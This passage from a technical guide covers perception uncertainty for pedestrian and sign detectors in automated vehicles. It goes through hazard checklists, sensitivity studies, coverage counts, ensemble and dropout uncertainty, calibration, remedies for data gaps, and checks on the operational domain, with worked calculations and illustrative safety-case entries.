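| Other than | A lamp casts an unexpected pattern of light. | The system assigns the wrong class. |
| Reverse | A light source casts a shadow. | A pedestrian walking away appears to approach. |
| Late | The camera's iris opens late. | The system identifies an object too late for safe behaviour. |
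| Intermittent | Not used | An object appears in some images and is missing from others. |

Molloy and McDermid added the guide word "intermittent" because of experience with real malfunctions. They concede that several of their guide words overlap and that "no" and "part of" may eventually merge into a single prompt for missed objects.

The analysis goes scenario by scenario, with a table that lists the deviation, hazard, road type, consequences, possible causes and any resulting safety requirement for each combination. In one row, a camera-based lane-centring system does not recognise the lane markings, and on a single-carriageway road the car may drift into oncoming traffic. The listed causes are a malfunctioning camera, misinterpreted camera data, data outside the valid range, and environmental factors that obscure the markings. Those environmental factors range from snow to low sun,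 and the CV-HAZOP checklist is a good way to break them down, so the two methods work better together than alone.

Molloy and McDermid argue that such problems still reach cars on the road, even though one might expect competent designers to find them anyway. They give the example of a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the conditions on their checklist make vision harder. They marked the affected areas in three image collections, including KITTI, and ran six algorithms that compute depth from a pair of cameras. The error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. The KITTI results are the least reliable, because reflections and very dark materials also disrupted the laser scanner that supplied the ground-truth depths. Conditions that are hard for the system under test can therefore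 also leave gaps in the ground truth for the affected areas.

### From a list to a model

A checklist of conditions does not show how they combine. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* proposes three steps for working this out, starting with a "state tree" that groups the sources of perception problems under self, environment and target. For the daylight detector, "self" includes the camera's focal length and height, "environment" includes the sun and a parked van, and "target" includes the pedestrian's height, clothing and distance.

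A "factor tree" then shows how these sources interact. Its leaves are the sources, its root is the task, and between them are perceptual factors such as glare, blur or the number of visible pixels. Some links are simple formulas. The visible height of a pedestrian in the image is

visible pixels = focal length in pixels × height × visible share / distance

Finally, a "perceptual factor model" predicts performance on the task, for example the probability of detecting a pedestrian who has 40 visible pixels in heavy rain. It can be a neural network or another statistical model, with either the sources or the factors as input. A safety case could then state that the detection rate falls to 90% in heavy rain instead of calling the detector "robust". The framework is a proposal without experimental results. Even a model fitted to light rain and to fog separately would have no data to support its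 predictions for the two together.

### From stopping distance to a sensor requirement

The pixel formula turns a braking calculation into a camera requirement. The earlier figure of 21 m for the daylight detector assumed hard braking at 6 m/s², which a wet road may not allow. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. With a coefficient of about 0.3, a car can brake at roughly 2.86 m/s².

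At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the car travels 11.1 m during a one-second delay and another 11.1²/(2 × 2.86) = 21.6 m while braking at 2.86 m/s², about 33 m in total. At that distance, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall spans 1,200 × 1.7/33, or about 62 pixels. If a parked car hides the lower half of the body, 31 pixels remain. With the 720-pixel focal length from the labelling example, the whole person would span 37 pixels and the visible half 19.

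The team can now write down a requirement and a limit:

- **Requirement:** at 33 m, the camera shows a standing adult at least 62 pixels tall, and the detector finds pedestrians with 31 or more visible pixels.
- **Limit:** the team makes no claim about anyone with fewer than 31 visible pixels.

The pixel-height limit excludes some people the system needs to detect. A child 1.1 m tall, for example, spans 40 pixels at 33 m, or 20 when half hidden. Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee visibility, since a person who spans 62 pixels can still disappear in glare. The team has to test how the detector performs in such conditions.

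### A sensitivity study, step by step

A sensitivity study changes conditions in a controlled way and measures how the output responds. Vassilev and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did this with five object detectors and a stop sign:

1. They fixed a scenario and a criterion. A car approaches the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and the detectors' average confidence has to reach 0.75 before the stopping distance of 25.55 m and then stay there.
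2. They chose the conditions. Cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and its direction each took three levels, and the sign was either unobstructed or had one of three obstacles. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs in the driving simulator CARLA.
3. They ran a baseline in clear weather with nothing in the way, which met the criterion comfortably.
4. They ran the other combinations and recorded the average confidence and the spread between detectors at each distance.
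5. They compared the weather settings in pairs. Fog and the height of the sun had the greatest effect.
6. They ran 1,056 more simulations with harsher weather and further obstacles, such as trees and graffiti.
7. They compared the results with two drives in a real car.

Occlusion alone was enough to cause failure. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign on a clear day, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 m and did not reach 0.75 until 13.55 m. Adding heavy cloud, moderate rain, moderate fog and darkness reduced that distance only to 11 or 12 m, so the ambulance accounts for most of the delay in this comparison.

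In one of the real drives, at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of the sign, and all five detectors gave the sign almost no confidence at the stopping distance of 19 m. Because the detectors agreed, software that checks only for disagreement between them would have raised no alarm. In the other drive, at 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at 28 m, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering. A test that recorded only the first detection would have missed this drop.

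The study is more useful for its method than for its performance results. The detectors were trained on a general image collection instead of driving data, which may explain some failures. The criterion was also too lenient in rain, because every simulated run used the stopping distance for a dry road. By the study's formula, the car would need about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

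The ranking of conditions also depends on the chosen levels. Fog at 67% of the simulator's maximum has no stated visibility in metres, so a team cannot directly compare it with the fog in its own ODD. If every combination is tested, the number of runs grows quickly. Adding a sixth weather setting with three levels would triple the 972 runs to 2,916. Vassilev and colleagues suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on the conditions with the greatest effect.

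### Detection distance on a test track

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, used real cameras and artificial rain on a test track in Virginia. A car recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m. For each image, the team multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. If y is this score and x the distance, the reliable detection distance is

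PCD = max {x : P(y > y₀) > p₀}

This is the farthest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen quality y₀ with more than a chosen probability p₀. To estimate that probability, the team fitted a smooth curve to the scores and calculated their scatter separately for different stretches of distance. They then averaged the result over many choices of y₀ and p₀. For the pedestrian, the averages in metres were:

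| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| DyHead | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 13.6 |

These averages include very strict thresholds, so they are not directly comparable with the 33 m requirement. They do help show whether the images lack information or the detector fails to use it. On the same images from the rainy day, YOLOX averaged 8.0 m and GLIP averaged 34.5 m, so the images evidently contained enough information to detect the pedestrian well beyond the distance at which YOLOX became unreliable.

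Some results are hard to explain. GLIP did better in rain than on a clear day, and all five detectors were worse at detecting pedestrians with streetlights than without, although streetlights helped four of the five detect the car. The comparison between rainy and clear days is uneven because the pedestrian images were taken from an average of 153 m on the rainy day and 108 m on the clear day. The dummy wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the rain, and pilot tests had shown that the poncho made it easier to see, so real pedestrians may be harder to detect.

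The test included no clear night, so the results cannot be used to separate the effect of darkness from that of rain at night. The rain rate is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 mm/h in the main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement. A team would need to resolve that difference before using these results to justify an ODD limit such as "rain up to 40 mm/h".

### Why simulated weather may not transfer

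Artificial rain on a test track can fall at the same rate in millimetres per hour as real rain but scatter light differently, because the same rate can come from many small drops or fewer large ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore requires artificial rain to match real rain in both its drops and its effect on perception. Testers first run the perception system in real rain and record the range of results. If artificial rain of nominally equal intensity produces results outside that range, they increase the uncertainty attached to the test.

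Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the CARLA simulator simplifies weather effects and produces sharp images even at speeds where a real camera would blur them. A detector may therefore pass a test in simulated fog but fail in real fog, or fail the simulated test only because the images look artificial.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports that weather in the CARLA simulator mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar stay close to ideal. The researchers added rain and fog effects to the lidar but left the radar unchanged, because bad weather affects radar little and no validated model of its degradation exists. Recordings from real trucks support the first reason, but a simulation with perfect radar will still tend to overstate how much radar helps.

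### Bad weather also affects the labels

Even in data recorded in real weather, comparing a detector's output with the labels can count label errors as detector errors. Assadi and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, apply the same metrics to human and automatic labels to track annotation noise and model behaviour separately across conditions. They also distinguish sensor and environment errors from limitations of the dataset.

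Rain can make labels less accurate as well as detections, so comparing the two can overstate how much the detector degrades. Suppose a detector's position estimates differ from the labels with a standard deviation of 25 cm in clear weather and 32 cm in rain, and different people's labels of the same object have a standard deviation of 10 cm in clear weather and 20 cm in rain. If the detector's errors and the labelling errors are independent, their variances add, so the detector's own error is √(25² − 10²) ≈ 23 cm in clear weather and √(32² − 20²) ≈ 25 cm in rain. The detector's error therefore grows by about 2 cm, rather than the 7 cm that the raw comparison suggests. The calculation fails if the labellers and the detector make the same mistake, such as placing a half-hidden pedestrian too far to the left.

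The Chalmers group wants to build a statistical model that predicts, for given conditions, the probability of detection, consistency over time, and errors in class, position and size. Simulations could use it in place of the perfect perception that most of them assume. The group chose the K-Radar dataset for the first phase. At the project's halfway point the model was still in development, and the group plans to include estimates for conditions that are rare or absent in the data.

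### Reducing the effect

The right mitigation for a given condition depends on whether the image still contains the information the detector needs. If it does, the team can collect more recordings of that condition and retrain the detector. Otherwise, the team needs a different sensor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).

Choosing a sensor involves trade-offs. For example, for an image 1,920 pixels wide, increasing the focal length from 720 to 1,200 pixels makes distant pedestrians appear larger but narrows the field of view from 106° to 77°. Pedestrians approaching from the side then enter the image later, and the car may need extra cameras.

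Fusion combines sensors with different weaknesses. Radar works in fog and darkness, but *RaUF* (2026) describes radar data as sparse and noisy, with ghost points that reflected signals create where no object exists. Suppose a camera misses 5% of pedestrians and a radar 10%, and the misses are independent. If the system acts on a report from either sensor, it misses 0.5% of pedestrians but also brakes for ghost points. If it requires both sensors to agree, it ignores most ghost points but misses 14.5% of pedestrians.

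Sensors often do not fail independently. A van that hides a child from the camera may also hide the child from a radar next to it, and fusing their data then does not help. A sensor in a different position could help, including one on another vehicle that shares its data.

Sensors can also disagree about where something is. In *Towards a Unified Uncertainty-Calculus for Environment Perception*, Schleiß (2025) notes that engineers can calculate the risk from failed sensors in standard redundant designs, but that it was unclear how different fusion methods affect risk. Schleiß proposes keeping expected and safe values separate. If a camera places a pedestrian at 30 m and a radar at 26 m, the expected distance might be 28 m, but the car should brake as if the pedestrian were at 26 m. Averaging the two measurements too early would discard the safer value.

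Narrowing the ODD helps even when no sensor can. If the car slows to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles, its stopping distance at 2.86 m/s² falls from 33 m to 20.5 m. At that distance, the half-hidden child spans 32 pixels instead of 20, just above the limit of 31. However, the journey takes longer, and the car still cannot stop in time for a child who first comes into view 10 m ahead.

### Entries for scene and sensor conditions

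The entry for scene uncertainty concerns partly hidden pedestrians. Its miss rates are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F3: parked vehicles hide part of a pedestrian. |
| Measure | At 33 m, the detector misses 2% of fully visible adults and 12% of half-hidden ones. |
| Mitigation | The team retrains the detector with more recordings of half-hidden people, which lowers the 12% to 6%. The car drives no faster than 30 km/h beside parked vehicles. |
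| What remains | The team makes no claim for people with fewer than 31 visible pixels. At 30 km/h on a wet road, the car cannot stop for someone who first appears less than 20.5 m ahead. |
| Claim affected | The detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. |

The entry for sensor properties uses the camera calculations above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F4: the camera's resolution is too low for the stopping distance on a wet road. |
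| Measure | At 33 m, an adult spans 37 pixels, while the requirement is 62. |
| Mitigation | The team chooses a lens with a focal length of 1,200 pixels and adds cameras at the sides. |
| What remains | The 62 pixels assume a clean lens and a sharp image. A tilt of 0.2° can still shift the estimated distance by almost 3 m. |
| Claim affected | The detector finds pedestrians at 33 m and reports their distance within the permitted error. |

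## Gaps in development data and limits of the trained model

When a person can find a pedestrian in an image but the detector cannot, the cause is usually the development data (F2) or the model (F6). Gaps in the data usually show up as weaknesses of the model, but the two need separate measures, because a detector can do well on a kind of scene that its training data lack and badly on one that they contain thousands of times. A team can measure coverage before training by counting what the recordings contain, but it needs the trained model's outputs to measure model uncertainty.

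### Describing and counting scenes

To measure coverage, developers choose attributes that could affect detection and give each one a short list of values. They have to cut continuous attributes such as distance into ranges. For the daylight detector, the list could look like this:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Person | Adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle |
| Distance | Under 10 m, 10 to 20 m, 20 to 35 m, over 35 m |
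| Hidden share | None, up to a third, up to two thirds, more |
| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun, deep shade |
| Road and weather | Dry, wet road, light rain, heavy rain |
| Background | Plain wall, parked vehicles, shop windows, vegetation |

Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many to record and test one by one. Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of one attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, for a total of 240. Coverage is the share of these 240 pairs that occur in the data. Each labelled pedestrian supplies 15 pairs, so about 20 well-chosen examples can supply them all.

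Combinatorial testing comes from software testing, where case studies found that many errors depend on one input or on two inputs together. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied it to a simulated scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. Their ten attributes allowed 9,216 combinations after they excluded impossible ones, such as a wet road without reflections. A standard tool covered all 321 remaining pairs of attribute values with 21 tests. By comparison, 21 randomly drawn tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 missed about three. Collecting data by driving without a plan resembles random drawing, so it tends to miss rare pairs.

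Even with full pairwise coverage, most combinations of three values can be missing. The six attributes have 1,280 such combinations, and 20 examples can contain at most 400 of them. A child in low sun on a wet road may therefore be absent even though all three pairs are present. Such interactions matter in practice. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes dataset. Both detectors missed 31% of all objects, but they missed 82% of distant pedestrians hit by few laser points. The joint effect of distance and point density on failures, which counts for single attributes would not show, was larger than the whole effect of viewing direction.

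One example of a pair gives almost no information about how often the detector fails on that pair. The count also covers only the values on the list, so *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) separates whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD from whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings.

Researchers disagree about how useful combinatorial coverage is for neural networks. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, respond to earlier criticism with experiments in which coverage helped select demanding test sets and robust training sets. The experiments used images of handwritten digits, which vary far less than street scenes. Coverage is best treated as a way to find gaps in the data, since high coverage is weak evidence that a detector works.

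### Coverage of real datasets

Gladisch and colleagues also measured pair coverage in two public driving datasets. The datasets lacked detailed scene descriptions, so the researchers used the presence or absence of each labelled class, such as "bridge" or "rider", as an attribute. For Cityscapes, this gave 34 attributes and 2,244 possible pairs of attribute values. The training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%, partly because no validation image showed a tunnel. Coverage was 96.4% for A2D2, a larger dataset.

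The Cityscapes training figure makes the gaps in the data look more serious than they are. Three of the 34 classes have the same value in every image; the recording car, for example, is always visible. These three classes account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and most of those 195 don't matter for safety. A team should check which pairs are missing before judging the data by the percentage.

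Conditions that engineers do care about can be almost absent. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, examined 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect. Simple image statistics and a small detector assigned the images to these groups:

| Condition | Share of the 1,000 images | Share of 200 images chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small or distant pedestrians | 24.9% | 83.0% |
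| Pedestrian close to a vehicle | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Blur | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Dense crowd | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Glare | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Night | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column shows the result when Hüger scored each image by the risky conditions it met and selected the 200 highest-scoring images. Selection found both night images but could not add more, and it left out all three images with glare. Hüger recommends reporting results for such groups with a statement that the evidence is limited.

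Hüger's headline result needs more caution. In the risk-based selection, 98.5% of images contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of randomly chosen images. But by definition only images with a risky condition can count, and just 366 of the 1,000 had one, so a random selection could hardly exceed 37%. The detector missed 87.3% of the labelled pedestrians in the risk-based selection and 95.5% in the random one, so the risk-based images were not harder by that measure. The risk-based selection does save reviewers from looking at images without relevant pedestrians.

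Coverage falls quickly as attributes are combined. *What to Test Next* (Aich, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases for driving models that answer questions about images. It uses seven scene attributes and one for question type, which allow 3,840 combinations. The best-covered of its seven initial test sets contains 941 examples but only 156 combinations, or 4%. The attribute values can be uncertain too. When four experts checked values that an AI model had assigned to 100 examples, they agreed in 83% of comparisons, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24.

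To choose the next tests, Aich and colleagues rank the missing combinations by how rare they are and how closely they resemble combinations on which the model already fails. With a budget of 500 or 1,000 combinations, two simpler methods found riskier combinations than the new method did for all three models tested. The new method did better with a budget of 5,000, but only 3,840 combinations exist, so that comparison gives little evidence of how well it chooses. Its lists were usually more varied, which is useful if the aim is to fill gaps in coverage.

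### Few examples of a rare kind

Even large datasets can contain few examples of several conditions occurring together. In the data described by *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 7% of the recordings were made at twilight, 5% in snowy or icy conditions and 8% on residential roads. If these conditions occurred independently, all three would coincide in 0.028% of the data.

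If a kind of scene makes up a share q of all scenes, the probability that it is absent from n independently drawn scenes is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.028%, a team needs about 10,700 scenes for a 95% chance of recording at least one. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) similarly treats scenarios as draws from an urn and calculates how many draws are needed to include every known category.

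The same expression limits what a team can conclude from a test without failures. Suppose that the detector misses a share p of all wheelchair users and that the team tests it on n independent cases. The probability of seeing no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team then asks how large p could be before such a result would occur less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, this gives p = 1 − 0.951, or about 4.9%. A detector that misses one wheelchair user in 21 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 60 cases. For larger samples, 3/n approximates the limit well. The team would need 299 cases without a miss to support a limit of 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%. A single miss in the 60 cases would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

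The formula assumes that the 60 cases are independent. If they are five video frames each of 12 people, and the detector tends to find a person in all five frames or in none, the sample is closer to 12 independent cases and the limit is about 22%. Teams should therefore count people and places rather than frames. The 60 cases must also resemble the wheelchair users the vehicle will meet, because the formula accounts only for chance.

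### Ensembles and dropout sampling

The coverage count does not show how a model handles the scenes it was trained on, or those it was not. Two common methods estimate this by producing several answers to the same image. An ensemble works as follows:

1. The team trains the same type of network several times, often five, with different random starting values.
2. Each network processes the same image and outputs boxes with scores.
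3. Software groups boxes that overlap closely and treats each group as one object.
4. The spread of the scores in a group indicates uncertainty about the class or existence of the object, and the spread of the boxes indicates uncertainty about its position.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for dropout sampling they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times and compare the outputs as they would for an ensemble.

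Both methods assume that training determines a network's answer where data are plentiful and leaves it partly to chance elsewhere. Suppose five networks give an adult on foot scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.93, and a wheelchair user 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.01 for the adult on foot and 0.26 for the wheelchair user. The wheelchair user's average score is 0.6, which a single network might also give a badly blurred adult. If all five networks gave the blurred adult about 0.6, the cause of the low score would more likely be the image than a lack of training.

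The spread is only a stand-in for model uncertainty. Vassilev and colleagues, who used the spread between their five stop-sign detectors, call it a heuristic surrogate for uncertainties they could not observe. Some evidence suggests that ensembles estimate model uncertainty better than dropout sampling does. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a measure that weights a driving model's errors by uncertainty. Replacing dropout sampling with an ensemble raised the measure's correlation with driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80, though dropout required less computation for large models.

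### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all detections with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be real objects of the stated class. To measure the difference, developers sort detections into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that is correct. The detection calibration error is the weighted average of these differences:

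D-ECE = Σ (share of detections in the group) × |average score − share correct|

For example, a detector makes 800 detections with an average score of 0.9, of which 85% are correct, and 200 with an average score of 0.6, of which 40% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%. A single score cannot be right or wrong in this sense, so, as Kläs notes, developers can evaluate uncertainty estimates only in sets. Kläs also warns that estimates based on the training data tend to be overconfident, so developers need labelled data not used in training.

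This error counts only detections, so it leaves out pedestrians the detector misses. A well-calibrated detector can still miss a large share of pedestrians.

### What comparisons have found

In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) started from Czarnecki and Salay's factors and concentrated on sensor properties, model uncertainty, coverage and operational domain uncertainty. They compared published work on tasks such as recognising traffic signs and predicting steering angles, but ran no new experiments. They rated the calibration of ensembles as good and that of dropout sampling as fair, though ensembles needed much more computation and memory. They suggested ensembles as the new standard method.

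Two studies from 2026 give a less uniform picture for object detectors. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, trained a camera detector on Cityscapes and tested it on ordinary images and on versions with artificial fog and 150 m visibility. They used five networks, which shared the part that extracts image features. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes with six networks or six dropout runs. The table gives their calibration errors in per cent, and lower is better:

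| Test | Single network | Dropout sampling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary images | 11.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, artificial fog | 17.1 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues, camera | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues, lidar | 15.5 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

On Cityscapes the ensemble was best calibrated and slightly more accurate than the single network. On nuScenes both methods were slightly worse calibrated than the single network, and the camera ensemble's average precision fell from 38.3 to 33.2.

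The way each team combined the answers probably explains part of the disagreement. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged the scores in each group of boxes, and report that their software often merged neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones close together. Yang and colleagues took the highest score in a group and reduced it if some runs had missed the object. When they tried plain averaging with their own related method, its calibration error rose from 10.4% to 14.1%, worse than the single network's 11.8%. An ensemble therefore will not necessarily improve a detector, so a team has to test the whole procedure, including the grouping step.

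Computational demand is a further obstacle in a vehicle. In Yang and colleagues' test, the ensemble took five times as long as the single network in the final stage of detection and had about twice as many parameters. Dropout sampling took only 1.7 times as long because its runs could proceed in parallel. Both methods can still be useful during development, when time matters less.

Correcting the scores afterwards takes less work. The developers hold back some labelled data, measure how often predictions with each score are correct, and fit a curve that converts raw scores into corrected ones. Using a separate curve for each class, Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced the error in the scores from 8.6% to 3.0% for the camera and from 15.5% to 1.9% for the lidar, with almost no change in accuracy. The corrected scores match average performance more closely, but the detector finds no additional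 pedestrians.

### Using uncertainty to find weaknesses

Czarnecki and Salay treat a low-confidence detection as a sign of a possible weakness that developers must diagnose. A team can run the detector over its recordings, rank the detections by low score or large spread, and have people inspect the most uncertain ones. The inspectors note the attributes of each scene and look for any that occur unusually often. If people under umbrellas make up 2% of pedestrians but 15% of uncertain detections, the team has a possible weakness to investigate.

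It then needs to work out the cause. The coverage count shows whether the training data contain enough people under umbrellas. If not, the problem belongs under F2. If they do, and the images and labels are sound, it belongs under F6, and more recordings of the same kind may not help much.

A second sensor can help identify pedestrians that a detector missed. Cao and colleagues sorted objects by whether their camera detector, their lidar detector, both or neither had found them. Only the lidar detector found 20.8% of pedestrians, and these cases provide a list of possible weaknesses in the camera detector. Both detectors missed another 37.1%, which only human labels revealed.

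### Confidently wrong models

The main objection to all these estimates is that a model can be wrong with high confidence. If no wheelchair user appears in the training data, all five networks in an ensemble may learn to treat wheelchairs as background, and the spread of their predictions will then be small. Arnez and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs can lead to wrong predictions with high confidence, and that a calibrated model does not stay calibrated for such inputs.

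Ensembles seem to react to unfamiliar conditions to some degree. In Yang and colleagues' test, artificial fog raised the calibration error of the single network by 5.3 percentage points and that of the ensemble by 2.3. But fog makes familiar objects harder to see, so this is weak evidence about how ensembles respond to kinds of objects missing from the training data.

Beemelmanns and colleagues model the internal features that the network computes for correctly detected training objects, and adjust the confidence of a new detection according to how typical its features are. On artificially corrupted camera data, ordinary correction for each class reduced the calibration error from 13.0% to 7.4%, and also using the features reduced it only slightly further, to 7.2%. The benefit was clearer when they trained and calibrated the detector on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore,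 where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The method still adjusts confidence only for objects that the detector reports.

The objection therefore holds against any safety argument that treats high confidence or close agreement as proof that the detector is right. It is weaker against using low confidence to find weaknesses, since a list of weaknesses can be useful without being complete. For known rare groups, labelled tests can show whether the detector is right. Inputs unlike anything the team has collected need other methods, which address the mismatch between development and operation.

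### Closing the gaps

**Targeted collection** is the most direct remedy for a known gap. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, propose comparing the intended ODD with the one existing recordings represent, planning drives to fill the difference, and repeating the process until coverage is adequate. Public maps can lead drivers to cobbled streets or narrow junctions. Weather data help somewhat, but a team can hardly schedule roadworks or the behaviour of other road users. The paper reports no results from a collection campaign.

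A higher coverage figure shows only that the team has collected the missing scenes. To show that the new data helped, the team has to retrain the detector and find a lower miss rate on other examples of the same kind, recorded in different places. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) compares performance with target values from the system requirements, which gives the team a reason to stop or continue collecting data.

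Synthetic data can supply combinations that are rare or dangerous to record. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), a program added six artificial images, one at a time, to five real ones until the set contained every pair of values. But simulated data can also have gaps. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares simulated traffic with real recordings and finds that one typical intersection pattern is almost completely absent from the simulation.

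Artificial training data has to be tested on real images. For example, it works if training with artificial children in low sun lowers the miss rate for real children in low sun. Aich and colleagues generated ten test images for untested conditions, and a driving model answered none of the multiple-choice questions on the eight night scenes correctly. As with simulated weather, the model may have failed because the images look artificial.

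**Active learning** selects the images that should improve the model most when only a limited number can be labelled. Selecting them by the model's own uncertainty has the blind spot described above, because the model may be confident even when it misses a person. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) instead selects images by the combinations of attribute values that occur in the unlabelled data but not in the labelled data. This avoids the blind spot for the listed attributes, but someone must first determine the attributes of the unlabelled images.

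To test whether actively choosing images was worthwhile, the team can train one detector with 5,000 images chosen this way and another with 5,000 random ones, then compare them on the same test set, which must be a representative sample rather than a collection of difficult images.

If the model still performs badly with sufficient data, the team should change the **architecture or training procedure**, for example by using larger input images or giving rare groups more weight. Because results vary with the random starting values, the team should train the old and new versions several times on the same data. The change worked if the improvement is clearly larger than this variation and performance has not dropped for any other group. After several rounds of changes, the team also needs a new test set, because it will have adapted the detector to the old one.

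### Entries for the daylight detector

The entry for development coverage concerns children in low sun. Apart from the 4.9% limit, its figures are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F2: the development data contain no children in low sun. |
| Measure | The data cover 231 of 240 value pairs. "Child" with "low sun" is one of the nine missing pairs. |
| Mitigation | The team records near schools on winter mornings, fills all nine gaps and retrains the detector. It keeps 60 different children in low sun for testing. |
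| What remains | The detector misses none of the 60, so the true miss rate could still be 4.9% (95% confidence). Of the 1,280 combinations of three values, 410 have no example. |
| Claim affected | The detector misses no more than the permitted share of pedestrians, including children in low sun. |

The entry for model uncertainty concerns people under umbrellas, who are well represented in the data. All its figures are invented:

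| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F6: the detector is unreliable for people under umbrellas, although the training data contain 4,000 of them. |
| Measure | The scores of five networks have an average standard deviation of 0.22 for these people and 0.05 for other pedestrians. The detector misses 9% of them and 2% of the others. |
| Mitigation | The team trains with larger input images. In three training runs, the miss rate on new test recordings falls to between 3.8% and 4.3%, and the rate for other pedestrians stays at 2%. |
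| What remains | The detector still misses people under umbrellas about twice as often as others. The comparison between networks cannot reveal weaknesses that all five share. |
| Claim affected | The detector misses no more than the permitted share of pedestrians in rain. |

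## Mismatch between development and operation

Operational domain uncertainty (F7) remains even when the development data cover the whole specification, because the situations and sensors on the road may differ from those used in development. Developers often discover such differences only once vehicles are driving.

### Leaving the domain, novelty and drift

A vehicle can leave its operational design domain (ODD), meet something new inside it, or stay inside while the domain slowly changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it. If the model fails to learn a sign because of poorly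 chosen training settings, the failure belongs under model uncertainty (F6).

The driving environment drifts, or changes slowly, even if the car never leaves its home city, as authorities redesign signs and manufacturers launch new types of vehicle. Kläs considers drift unavoidable in the long run for any complex task that does not rest on stable physical laws, because test data always come from the past. The detector's test results gradually become less representative of current driving conditions, even though the detector itself has not degraded.

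The right response to a mismatch depends on what has changed. Let x be the input and y the correct answer. In a covariate shift, the distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, as when a team trains a model on daytime images and uses it at night. Hodge and colleagues also count many sensor problems as covariate shifts, such as blurred images or vibration from a worn mounting. In a semantic shift, the correct answers change because a new class appears or an existing class gets a new definition. Developers can often correct a covariate shift by recording more data or repairing a sensor, but a semantic shift also requires new definitions and labels.

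### Checks on known limits

If engineers can write down a limit of the domain, software can check it while the car is driving:

1. The engineers express the limit as a measurable parameter, such as the permitted area, the time of day or the maximum snowfall.
2. The car determines the current value, for example from GPS, a clock or a camera.
3. Software compares the value with the limit.
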